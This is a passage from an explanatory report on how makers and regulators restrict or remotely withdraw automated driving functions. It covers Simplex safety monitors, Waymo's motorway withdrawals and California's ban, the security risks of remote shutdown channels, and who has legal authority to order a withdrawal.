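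Simplex was originally a way to test new controllers and update control software on running systems, so it suits a maker that keeps changing its AI component. The design lets the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. The aim is not to make that controller fully verifiable, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

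The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still rescue the car. If the safe controller takes $\tau$ seconds to respond and brakes at $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 72 km/h, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², needs about 39 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the safe controller only when an obstacle is 30 metres away, the car will hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h even if the safe controller works perfectly.

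Nesti and colleagues built the design on a single chip. They used a hypervisor, a program that keeps several operating systems apart, to separate the neural networks from the software for sensing, safe control and monitoring. They tested the design on a pendulum that a motor must keep upright and on a small rover with a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. On the rover, the monitor could enforce limits on speed and distance from obstacles. The backup prevented failures caused by the learned controller in both systems, although neither is as complex as a car in traffic.

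This separation could also make remote disablement safer. The hypervisor can shut down a compromised part and restore a trusted copy while the other part keeps running. A maker could use a similar arrangement to switch off a faulty neural network and leave the car able to brake. But both parts depend on the same chip, so a chip failure could disable both. Separate computers avoid that, but they take up more space, add weight and use more power.

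### What the safe controller can guarantee

Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, applies the idea to obstacle detection. A conventional lidar program checks whether the neural network has missed something in the car's path. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller. With invented values of $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres, the program is certain to detect a 60 cm box from 40 metres away, just far enough for the car in the earlier example to stop from 72 km/h. It is certain to detect a 30 cm box only within 10 metres, which would limit the same car to about 33 km/h.

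Lowering the car's speed makes a weak sensor adequate. However, a car doing 33 km/h on a motorway endangers the traffic behind it, so the maker may also have to keep the car off motorways.

The safety program in Perception Simplex can only order a full stop, and Bansal and colleagues note that its caution can substantially reduce performance even when the neural network has no fault. For example, a learned planner might make a dangerous choice once in 10,000 hours, while its monitor catches 99% of those choices but raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. In a million hours, the monitor would prevent 99 dangerous events and order 10,000 needless stops. If the car stops in a lane of moving traffic each time, the monitor may do more harm than good.

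Their own design, Synergistic Simplex, tries to avoid some of these stops. When the safety program finds that a planned action breaks a limit, it sends the limit back to the neural network and asks for a new plan. It overrides the network only if the new plan also breaks the limit. Bansal and colleagues prove that the car always ends up with a safe action, under three assumptions:

- The checker never approves an unsafe action.
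- The car starts in a state from which the safety program can produce a safe action, and at least one such action always leads to another state of that kind.
- The safety program is operating within the conditions for which engineers verified it.

If the monitor is faulty, the first assumption fails and the proof offers no protection. The same can happen if the neural network and the monitor share a sensor. Dirt on a shared lidar, for example, can hide an obstacle from both. A careless update could also break both at once if the maker changes them in one package.

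The monitor also has to check for the right danger. Perception Simplex detects that an obstacle exists but does not classify it. A car that drives between two traffic cones into a closed lane may hit nothing, so a collision monitor would not intervene. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026) identifies the same gap in earlier work, which mostly checks for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. Its framework instead evaluates whether a high-level command will keep the vehicle out of restricted regions and leave it able to finish its task. Such a monitor could enforce a motorway ban inside the car if its map is correct.

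| Way of narrowing | Main cost | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare hardware | Money, weight, power and testing | A cause that affects both copies |
| Simplex | A second controller to verify, and needless stops | A fault in the monitor, a shared sensor, or a danger the monitor does not check for |
| Lower speed | Longer trips, and a slow car among faster ones | A fault that extra time does not cure, such as misreading a police signal |
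| Smaller operational design domain | Lost trips and detours | Failure to detect that the car is outside the domain |

### A restriction that depended on the weather

Waymo's flood recall shows how the last of these can fail. After a car drove into floodwater on 20 April 2026, the company used maps and weather controls to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. In May, a storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service issued any alert. The Next Web reported that Waymo's weather monitoring relied partly on such alerts and that the restriction did not prevent an incident in Atlanta.

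Waymo told AJC (2026), the Atlanta newspaper, that official alerts were only one of its inputs and that the storm had developed rapidly and had not been predicted. One passenger said her car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. Waymo did not answer when AJC asked how a car would respond to flooding from a source such as a burst water main. Weather forecasts cannot predict a burst main, so the car would have to recognise deep water and stop, which the recalled software had failed to do.

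### Waymo's two motorway withdrawals

Waymo opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's motorways without public passengers. After the six construction-zone incidents in Phoenix, it restricted motorway driving in April 2026 until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way, according to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA.

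The next day, Waymo's safety committee restricted motorway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the causes. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reported that the pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and that Waymo also cited flooded roads. Service continued on other streets.

The software update that followed in June improved the recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one, a form of degraded operation. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began returning cars to motorways on 25 June, four days before the last driverless car had the update. Public trips resumed on 29 July in Phoenix, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to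 run on freeways again* (2026).

The incursions began again in October. Potter wrote in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, placed the incident "last week", which would be several days later. If KQED's date is right, the incident happened after Waymo began updating its software on 6 November.

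Another car came up to a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where officers had closed lanes to clear debris and were holding traffic behind their patrol cars. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, then rejoined the queue after an officer swerved into the gap. Potter dates this to 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, gives 10 November.

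The police had not been in contact with Waymo, so no map of planned closures could have included the traffic break, and the car had to recognize it from what the officers were doing.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing cars without a driver on any motorway in the state. The order became public on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reported that before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo planned to keep testing on motorways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto.

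California's order did not apply elsewhere, but Waymo also withdrew from motorways in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026), the company said it wanted to evaluate its performance and that the US 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

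### Why the earlier restrictions did not end the danger

The department stressed that the November incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. The motorway restriction did work while it was in force. A driverless car barred from motorways cannot enter a motorway construction zone, and Waymo's recall report lists no such incident between 19 May and 25 June. Waymo then lifted the restriction because it believed it had repaired the software, but the repair was inadequate.

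The gradual return may have given false reassurance. In October and early November, Waymo had eight incidents in 37 days. If the software was just as faulty between 25 June and 29 July, but the cars drove a tenth as far on motorways each day, there was about a 48% chance of seeing no incident in those 34 days. Waymo has not published the mileage, so the real chance could be much higher or lower. A company needs to decide beforehand how many miles would count as evidence, using the same arithmetic as for a staged release.

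The main difference between California's order and Waymo's own restrictions is who decides when to lift them. The order's boundary is also easy to detect, because a car can tell from its map that it is about to join a motorway, whereas the software failed at recognising construction zones. However, the order also rules out all the motorway miles that the cars would have driven safely.

A boundary that is easy to set may not match the fault, though. Officers also direct traffic on city streets, and Waymo recalled its whole fleet over police hand signals a week after the order took effect. Lower speeds on those streets don't help a car understand an officer, but they provide some protection, because a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) has less than a sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 65 mph (105 km/h).

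### Comparing crash rates

Whether to continue, restrict or withdraw a function depends partly on what replaces it. In a hypothetical fleet, a driving function has 2 crashes per million miles, and the driving that replaces it has 4. A newly discovered defect adds 10 crashes per million miles, but only in the 5% of miles driven in certain conditions.

- Continuing gives $2 + 0.05 \times 10 = 2.5$ crashes per million miles.
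- Full withdrawal gives 4.
- Restriction, if it bars exactly the affected 5%, gives $0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 4 = 2.1$.

Restriction is the best choice here, and full withdrawal is the worst. Withdrawal would be better than leaving the defect alone only if $2 + 0.05d > 4$, that is, if the defect added more than 40 crashes per million affected miles.

The replacement rate can reverse the order.

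| Crashes per million miles in the replacement | Continue | Withdraw | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 11 | 2.45 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 40 | 3.9 |

If passengers would switch to something safer than the robotaxi, such as a train, withdrawing it completely is best. The row with 11 corresponds roughly to Waymo's claim of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and there restricting the robotaxi is barely better than continuing. The bottom row uses the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes, which Potter also reports. In that row, even the faulty function is safer than its replacement in the affected conditions, so continuing is best.

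Waymo could not simply use those last two rows to defend its motorway service, because a passenger whose robotaxi is barred from the motorway can often take the same robotaxi along ordinary streets instead of switching to a human driver. Detours also add distance. If the robotaxi has 3 crashes per million miles on streets and the trip becomes 1.4 times as long, the replacement rate is 4.2 crashes for every million motorway miles avoided.

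The calculation also assumes that the maker can identify the affected 5% of miles. If it can bar only half of them, the overall rate rises from 2.1 to 2.3. If it also bars a tenth of the safe miles by mistake, the rate reaches 2.49, and the restriction achieves almost nothing. Barring an affected mile lowers its rate from 12 to 4, while barring a safe mile raises its rate from 2 to 4. In this example, a restriction is therefore worthwhile only if at least one in five of the miles it bars is affected.

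If active construction zones made up, say, 1% of motorway miles, a ban on all motorway driving would pass that test only if the defect added more than 200 crashes per million affected miles. Waymo reported no collisions in its autumn incidents, so on a simple count the ban looks excessive.

But 11 incursions without a collision are also consistent with a collision in as many as 24% of incursions. People on foot work in these closures, so one collision could kill several of them, and a crash count is the wrong measure if it gives that collision the same weight as a minor one. The calculation also adds together the risks to passengers and road workers. Koopman and Widen would reject this if it left the workers in avoidable danger. California's decision is easier to defend as a limit on the risk to workers than as a way to minimise total crashes, and a more precise restriction would be even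 better once Waymo can show that its cars recognise closures.

### When the driver is the replacement

Restricting a Level 2 driver-assistance system leaves more of the driving to the driver. The crash rate then depends on whether the driver notices the change.

In 111 of the crashes covered by NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, drivers had apparently switched off the automatic steering without noticing. They had in effect narrowed the function themselves, because the cruise control still worked. That may have made it harder to notice that the automatic steering was off.

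This evidence comes only from crashes, so it does not show how many other drivers noticed in time. But it suggests that some drivers fail to notice the loss of steering assistance even when they caused it themselves. A driver is probably no more likely to notice a restriction the maker sent overnight, unless the car announces it clearly.

Disabling part of a feature may be more dangerous than disabling all of it. If a maker disables lane keeping but leaves cruise control on, the car maintains its speed while it drifts out of its lane. Tesla's optional single-pull setting avoids this by cancelling both at once.

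When driver assistance is restricted by place, the car can warn the driver before it reaches the boundary, which it cannot do before a sudden fault. At 110 km/h, a 10-second warning has to begin about 300 metres before the boundary. If the driver does not respond, the car still needs a way to slow down safely, so the assistance cannot simply end at the boundary.

Makers also struggle to estimate how safely people drive without the function. Drivers tend to use assistance on easy roads and in good weather, so comparing crashes per mile with and without it can make the assistance look safer than it is. A maker that relied on that comparison would overestimate the harm of withdrawing the function and might leave a defective one on too long.

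## Does a remote shutdown channel create more danger than it removes?

A maker can restrict or disable a function remotely only if its cars accept its commands, and critics of this power point out that the cars may also accept commands from the wrong person. A thief could steal the keys that sign shutdown orders, or an outsider could find a flaw that lets a forged order through. An employee, or a government with power over the maker, could misuse a genuine order. Someone could also send an order by mistake, for example by selecting the whole fleet instead of a test group. Any of these orders could reach every car at once.

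This argument needs evidence that the wrong people can get such access and will use it to do harm. There is much more evidence of access than of harm.

### Access that tests have shown

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away through its entertainment system's mobile connection. Andy Greenberg, a Wired journalist who had agreed to the experiment, was driving on a motorway in St Louis when they disabled the accelerator. Jeep's owner, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles that month. It blocked the researchers' route into the car on the mobile network, and owners or dealers installed the repair from a USB stick. Miller and Valasek reached the car's controls through a link meant for other purposes, without needing a remote off switch.

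Unlike the people who broke into the Jeep, Yutong, the maker of Oslo's Chinese buses, has access by design. In 2025, the city's operator, Ruter, tested a new Yutong bus against a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* explains that the VDL bus cannot receive wireless updates. Yutong can reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card for updates and diagnostics, and this connection extends to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter therefore believes that Yutong could in theory stop the bus, but it did not report stopping one this way. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter has more than 100 Yutong buses and says nobody can drive them remotely.

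Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, it told a German newspaper that the bus's telematics unit has no physical connection to its steering, propulsion or brakes. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Ruter's concern was the power supply, and a bus without power stops even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. They do disagree about updates, which Yutong says affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Ruter's account is somewhat stronger because it is based on an examination of a bus rather than only a description.

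Ruter also said experts had found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform whose clients include Yutong. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Such weaknesses can give an outsider some of the maker's access, so trusting the maker is not enough.

In 2026, the Australian security firm Fortify Labs simulated a maker's remote access to a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup, for the television programme *Four Corners*. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the team assumed this access and aimed to show how somebody could abuse it. The team first needed physical access to the car, kept it disconnected from BYD's servers, and attached its own hardware for part of the demonstration.

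BYD objected that the tester had tapped into the car's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026). Fortify Labs' simulation is evidence of what someone with access could do. Fortify Labs did not claim that strangers can break into a Shark 6 remotely, which is the claim BYD's objection would answer well. The separation between parts of the car's computer also kept the team away from more sensitive components, such as the cameras.

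### Misuse and mistakes on record

None of these tests found that anyone had misused a vehicle. Ruter stressed that it had no evidence of misuse, according to ScandAsia. In September 2025, Denmark's civil protection agency told Movia, the public transport company for Copenhagen and the rest of eastern Denmark, that it knew of no case of an electric bus being remotely deactivated. In its letter, attached to Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), the agency still advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on the whole fleet. It said this could happen with any maker's components. More than two-thirds of Movia's electric buses in service were Chinese, and Yutong alone had made 43%.

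Movia later commissioned a review from the consultancy EY and said the review gave no documented reason to single out Chinese buses as a greater risk. However, EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*.

Remote shutdown of cars has clearly been misused at least once. Kevin Poulsen reported in Wired in March 2010 that a former employee of a dealership in Austin, Texas, had used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The dealership used the system to disable the cars of buyers who missed payments. It could keep a car from starting but could not stop one that was running, so the owners were stranded at home or at work rather than on a motorway.

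In October 2025, a faulty Jeep update reached about 24,000 hybrids, although nobody intended any harm. Makers therefore need to guard against their own errors as well as intruders.

The lack of known attacks on buses is not very reassuring, because a hostile government would have good reason to save its access for a crisis. In the Norwegian commentary *ITS Norway mener*, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) ask whether the country's buses would keep working if their maker were on the opposing side during geopolitical tensions.

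Remote locks have already been used in a war. In 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some went to Chechnya, more than 700 miles (1,100 km) away, where the thieves could not start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely, according to Fylyppov and Lister in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The details come from one unnamed contact in Melitopol. However, the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad, whose machines were among those stolen, said publicly that the machines had been "remotely locked", according to DW.

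The lock was useful here, and it endangered nobody because the harvesters were standing still. It may not have lasted, though. The contact said the thieves had found consultants to try to bypass it, and experts told DW this might be possible. A remote lock works best against someone who has limited time alone with the machine. The case also shows why a buyer might worry, since whoever locked these harvesters could presumably have locked a paying customer's too.

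### Restricting who controls the link

The United States has responded by restricting who may supply the connection. A rule that took effect in March 2025 bans the import and sale of passenger vehicles whose communication systems or automated driving software come from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the communication hardware ban with model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025).

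The bureau's reasons are that an adversary could extract sensitive data from the vehicles and manipulate them remotely. The rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), argues that China and Russia can legally compel companies to cooperate with their security services, and adds that China has already placed malware on US infrastructure networks. These are reasons to expect a government to misuse access to cars, but not examples of one doing so.

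The bureau considered six vehicle systems but narrowed the rule to two, partly because commenters found six too broad. It dropped battery management, although the rule still covers the kind of mobile link that lets Yutong reach its bus's power supply. It also left buses and lorries for a later rule, so this one doesn't cover buses like those in Oslo at all.

The US connected-car rule also affects some American companies. Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus, according to *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 4 December 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) reported a bipartisan agreement on a draft bill that would ban vehicles and connected technology tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, in stages from January 2027. Also in January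 2027, China will start requiring newly approved models with driver assistance to support remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026).

Banning certain suppliers changes who can misuse the remote link but does not limit what the link can do. Miller and Valasek took over a Jeep, which is an American brand, and someone who stole an American manufacturer's cryptographic keys could stop an American fleet.

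Norway's government has proposed security guidance for public buyers of buses and an exemption from the zero-emission requirement where needed for security, according to Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). Breivik and Tjomsland reply that switching to diesel would not help, because diesel buses also run on software.

Breivik and Tjomsland also doubt that an operator can disconnect a bus just by removing its SIM card. Bus-News had reported that this would cut the connection immediately, but they point out that Ruter's test never demonstrated it. The test only led to a suggestion that operators could isolate the communication module. A bus may also have Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a second SIM built into a chip. Further tests were due in autumn 2026.

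### Off command or renewable permission

Engineers can also reduce the danger through the design of the shutdown. If the design uses an off command, a function stays on until the car receives a valid command. The alternative is a signed permission, stored in the car, that expires after a set time. The car regularly requests a new one. To withdraw the function, the maker stops renewing the permission, and the car switches the function off when the last one expires.

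| Event | Off command | 1-hour permission | 24-hour permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker withdraws the function | Off as soon as the order arrives | Off within 1 hour | Off within 24 hours |
| Somebody blocks one car's link | Stays on | Off within 1 hour | Off within 24 hours |
| The maker's servers fail for 3 hours | No effect | The whole fleet loses the function | No effect if cars renew every hour |
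| An intruder wants to shut down the fleet | Must steal a key or forge an order | Must keep the servers offline for 1 hour | Must keep the servers offline for a day |

If a dangerous function needs regularly renewed permission to run, somebody can't keep it running indefinitely by blocking the link, as they could if stopping it required a shutdown command. But a long network failure will also shut the function down, and an intruder can cause a shutdown without any key by blocking the link.

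The effect of an outage depends on how early the cars renew. Suppose a permission lasts $L$ hours and cars renew it every $r$ hours, at times spread evenly across the fleet. When the network fails, each car has between $L - r$ and $L$ hours left. For an outage of $D$ hours, with $D$ between those two values, the share of cars that lose the function is

$$\frac{D - (L - r)}{r}.$$

If cars renew a 24-hour permission every hour, an outage has no effect for the first 23 hours, and after 23.5 hours half the fleet has lost the function. If they renew it only when it expires, a 3-hour outage affects an eighth of the fleet. Early renewal requires only a few extra messages, so a maker has little reason to have cars wait until the permission expires.

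A maker can also combine the two designs. It sends an off command, which takes effect quickly in every car it can reach, and stops renewing the permission, which covers the rest within a day.

The car must also stay safe when its permission to drive lapses. If the Wuhan robotaxis stopped because they had lost contact with Baidu's servers, they behaved as if their permission lasted only moments and had lapsed while they were in moving traffic. It would be safer if a lapse prevented the car from starting its next trip.

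### Approvals, keys and parked cars

Makers can require two people to approve a shutdown. Suppose each approver's login has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that both are stolen in the same year is 1 in 10,000.

However, if both approvers must sign and each responds within 10 minutes only 90% of the time, the maker can send an urgent order that quickly only 81% of the time. Letting any two of five approvers sign raises this to 99.95%, but it also raises the chance that a thief gets two logins to about 1 in 1,000. The real chance may be higher, since one fraudulent email can fool several people. A second approver prevents mistakes only if they read the order before signing it.

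Signing shutdown orders and software with different keys is also safer. The car can then accept only a few fixed orders under the shutdown key, such as "finish this trip and park". Someone who stole that key could strand passengers but could not install software that disables the brakes. The maker can also keep its software keys offline, as Uptane recommends for the most important ones, while keeping the shutdown key ready for an emergency.

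A car can also be built to carry out a shutdown only when it is parked. It has to determine this from its own sensors, because an intruder could falsify anything in the shutdown order. A private car driven for an hour a day is parked 96% of the time, so this causes little delay. Buses and robotaxis spend much more of the day in traffic, so a withdrawal takes longer to reach them all.

This limit prevents a false order from stopping cars on a motorway, but the order can still do harm. If a city's buses all fail to start at five in the morning, many people cannot get to work. Breivik and Tjomsland note that Norway also relies on its buses for evacuations.

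### Limiting how many cars an order can reach

Suppose a maker caps shutdown orders at 1% of its fleet per hour. If staff discover a false order after 30 minutes, it has reached only 0.5% of the cars. But withdrawing a function that really is dangerous takes 100 hours, and the average car keeps that function for 50 hours.

An invented fleet of 4,000 robotaxis shows how to choose a cap. The cars average 10 miles an hour over each 24 hours. Once a year, a defect appears that causes one crash per million miles and takes 100 hours to repair. Without a withdrawal, the fleet would drive 4 million miles in that time, and the defect would cause four crashes. A false order comes once in 20 years, staff discover it after 30 minutes, and one in 100 of the cars it stops causes a crash.

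| Cap per hour | Cars a false order stops | Time for a genuine withdrawal | Crashes the withdrawal prevents per year | Net crashes prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 200 | 10 hours | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 2 hours | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| No cap | 4,000 | Minutes | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The last column subtracts the average yearly crashes from false orders. A 10% cap is the best of these options, and a 1% cap is no better than none. With the 1% cap, the last car loses the function just as the repair arrives.

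The shutdown channel prevents more crashes than it causes in every row. Without a cap, this would no longer be true if false orders came more often than once in 10 years, but with the 10% cap it would still be true with a false order every year.

These results depend heavily on how dangerous a stopped car is. If only one stopped car in 1,000 causes a crash, having no cap is as good as a 10% cap. If many cars stop close together, as in Wuhan, the harm per car is higher and the cap should be tighter. A maker can therefore set different caps for different orders. A false order to finish the trip and park does little physical harm, so it needs only a loose cap, while an order to stop immediately needs a tight one. The maker can also raise the cap when more people approve an order. For example, two people could authorise orders to 10% of the fleet per hour, and four could authorise orders to all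 of it.

The cap is useless if an intruder can switch it off, which they could do by taking over a server that both sends the orders and counts them. It is safer to have a separate device sign each order for one named car and stop signing at the cap. The device has to count orders when it signs them, because they might not take effect until days later, when orders have already reached the whole fleet.

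### Does an update channel carry the same power?

Supporters of a central switch can reply that removing the off command gains little, because anyone who can update a car can already stop it. The evidence supports much of this. The access that worried Ruter was a link for updates and diagnostics, and an ordinary update made the Jeep hybrids lose power. A maker, or a thief with all of its keys, could usually stop its cars without an off command.

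The two channels, however, differ in speed and in who can use them. An update takes time to install and usually requires the car to be parked, whereas an off command may take effect within seconds, even while the car is moving. A maker may give many more employees access to a shutdown button than to its software keys, so that customer service can lock stolen cars, for example. Removing a poorly protected off command therefore makes a fleet safer, especially from mistakes and disgruntled employees.

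Removing a well-protected shutdown channel could increase the danger. A command that can only park cars is less powerful than an update channel that can rewrite their brake software. Without that command, the maker would have to disable a dangerous function through a hurried and therefore riskier update.

People who want less remote power would therefore gain more by limiting what updates can reach. If Yutong is right that its updates cannot affect the controls of its buses, the buses already have such a limit. But Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the maker runs the update process, which is encrypted and not open to outsiders. That is also a problem for Ruter's plan to delay and inspect updates. If the operator receives only encrypted files, it can tell that an update has arrived but not what it will do, so it needs the maker to supply a readable version.

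An operator can avoid the problem by buying vehicles without wireless updates, like the VDL bus, but then someone has to repair each vehicle's software in person. This is manageable for buses, because they return to a depot where mechanics can update them by cable. Private owners are harder to reach, and the US recall figures suggest that many more of their cars would stay unrepaired.

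## Who may order a function withdrawn

A remote shutdown channel needs rules about who may use it, even if no intruder can break into it. Usually only someone with the maker's cryptographic keys can switch off a function remotely. A regulator, fire chief or owner has to get the maker to do it, take away the maker's permission to operate, or deal with one car by hand.

| Who gives the order | Legal ground | Reach | Speed |
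|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Ownership of the cars, contracts with buyers, or the duty to remedy defects | Whole fleet | Minutes to hours |
| Fleet operator | Ownership or lease of the vehicles | Its own vehicles | As fast as staff can call them in |
| NHTSA | Federal recall law | Every car with the defect | Months or years if the maker objects |
| California DMV | Permit rules | One company's driverless cars in the state, or only some roads, hours or weather | At once for an imminent hazard, otherwise after 30 days' notice |
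| Police and fire services in California | Emergency rules for driverless cars | One car, or all those in an area | 30 seconds to reach the company's staff, two minutes for a fleet order |
| Owner | Ownership | One car | At once |

### Makers and fleet operators

A robotaxi company that owns its cars, as Waymo does, can withdraw a function without anyone's consent. Waymo took its cars off motorways on 19 May, 29 days before it filed the construction-zone recall with NHTSA.

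A carmaker that withdraws a function from cars it has sold relies on its contracts with the buyers or on its duty to remedy safety defects. Smith points out that recall law covers only safety problems, so a carmaker cannot rely on it to remove a function for commercial reasons.

A fleet operator that buys its vehicles can park them but usually can't change their software. Ruter could park its Yutong buses immediately, but it would need Yutong's help to disable one faulty function and keep the buses running.

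Makers can act fastest, but a withdrawal costs them revenue and draws attention to a fault. The public therefore also depends on authorities that can order a withdrawal when a maker waits too long.

### US federal recall law

A federal recall order covers every car with the defect, but NHTSA cannot issue one immediately. Under the U.S. Code section *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, the agency must first make an initial decision that a defect exists, inform the maker immediately and publish a notice. The maker and other interested people must then have an opportunity to argue that there is no defect or that it does not affect safety. NHTSA can order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect only after it has heard those arguments and made a final decision.

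The procedure does not let NHTSA switch off a function while it investigates. Under a later section of the U.S. Code, if the maker contests the order in court, the government can require the maker to send owners a provisional notice describing the alleged defect and the risk. Drivers can then decide whether to stop using the function, but a robotaxi passenger has no such control over the software.

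Makers usually file recalls before NHTSA reaches a final decision. The law requires them to report a defect once they learn of it and decide in good faith that it is related to safety. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, and Tesla filed its recall 28 months later without a formal order. In the earlier example, a defect in 100,000 cars causes 0.4 crashes a day, so about 340 crashes would happen before a withdrawal that took this long.

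### California's permit powers

California can act much faster because a driverless car needs the state's permission to operate. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in 2026, gives the department two ways to act.

Ordinarily, the department gives 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts a permit. A company that wants a hearing before the order takes effect must ask within 10 days. If the department has not held the hearing and ruled by the date the order is due to take effect, it must postpone the order.

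On the immediate route, the order applies at once and stays in force while the company challenges it. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the department must provide within 21 days of the request. A company could therefore lose several weeks of service if the order is mistaken. If the order is correct, using the ordinary route instead would leave the defect on the road for 30 days, in which time there would be 12 more crashes in the same example.

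An imminent hazard is one ground for an immediate order. California DMV's draft companion rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), defined such a hazard as a condition likely to cause a severe injury before an investigation could finish. The department barred Waymo from motorways on this ground six days after the US 101 incident, going by the date in Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

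The department can also suspend service over an open federal recall of the automated driving system, but only for the recalled cars. Waymo's November recalls covered its entire driverless fleet, so the rule's wording would have allowed the department to suspend all of the company's driverless service in the state. The department has kept to the motorway ban, which suggests that it treats a recall as a reason to consider suspension, not as an automatic trigger.

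A permit order applies only within the state. The rules cover only Levels 3 to 5, so they give the department no authority over Level 2 assistance such as Autopilot. Federal law may also override parts of the rules. Inside Global Tech warns that some design requirements, such as a two-way voice link for emergency crews, may intrude on NHTSA's authority.

### Orders from police and firefighters

Since 1 July 2026, California's rules have also let people at an emergency give orders to driverless cars. The duties apply to companies with Level 4 or 5 vehicles under 10,001 pounds (4,536 kg):

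- Staff must answer a dedicated emergency telephone line within 30 seconds whenever a car is on a public road, and must know the car's situation.
- An official standing near the car must be able to reach such staff through its voice link, also within 30 seconds.
- The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- When an official declares an area closed, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

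The two-minute deadline applies to the company's message, and the rule sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car 1 km inside the area would need another minute and a half to get out at 40 km/h, and much longer in a traffic jam.

An earlier draft would have banned driverless cars from operating in the area. Commenters objected that this went beyond the state law behind the rule, and the department changed the definition to match, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department's press release still describes the stricter version, in which any car inside must leave and no other may enter. It adds that a company whose cars break the restriction may face limits on its permit. A company could therefore still lose permission to operate if it sends its message on time but leaves a car in front of a fire engine.

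The press release also lists access to a manual override as a requirement, but the rule requires access only if the car has an override system. If the car has none, a firefighter depends on the remote staff, who may be unreachable if the network fails. The rules do require a redundant communications network and a plan for losing the connection.

Police officers can also report a driverless car's traffic violation on a new form. The company must pass the form to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The department can then use the form as evidence for an order that can stop the company's fleet.

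### China's permit pause and draft law

After the Wuhan stoppage, China paused new permits for every robotaxi company for several months, even though only Baidu's cars had frozen. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported on 23 July that authorisation was in force again. The stoppage was still unexplained in public, so the return of permits is not evidence that anyone had found and fixed the cause.

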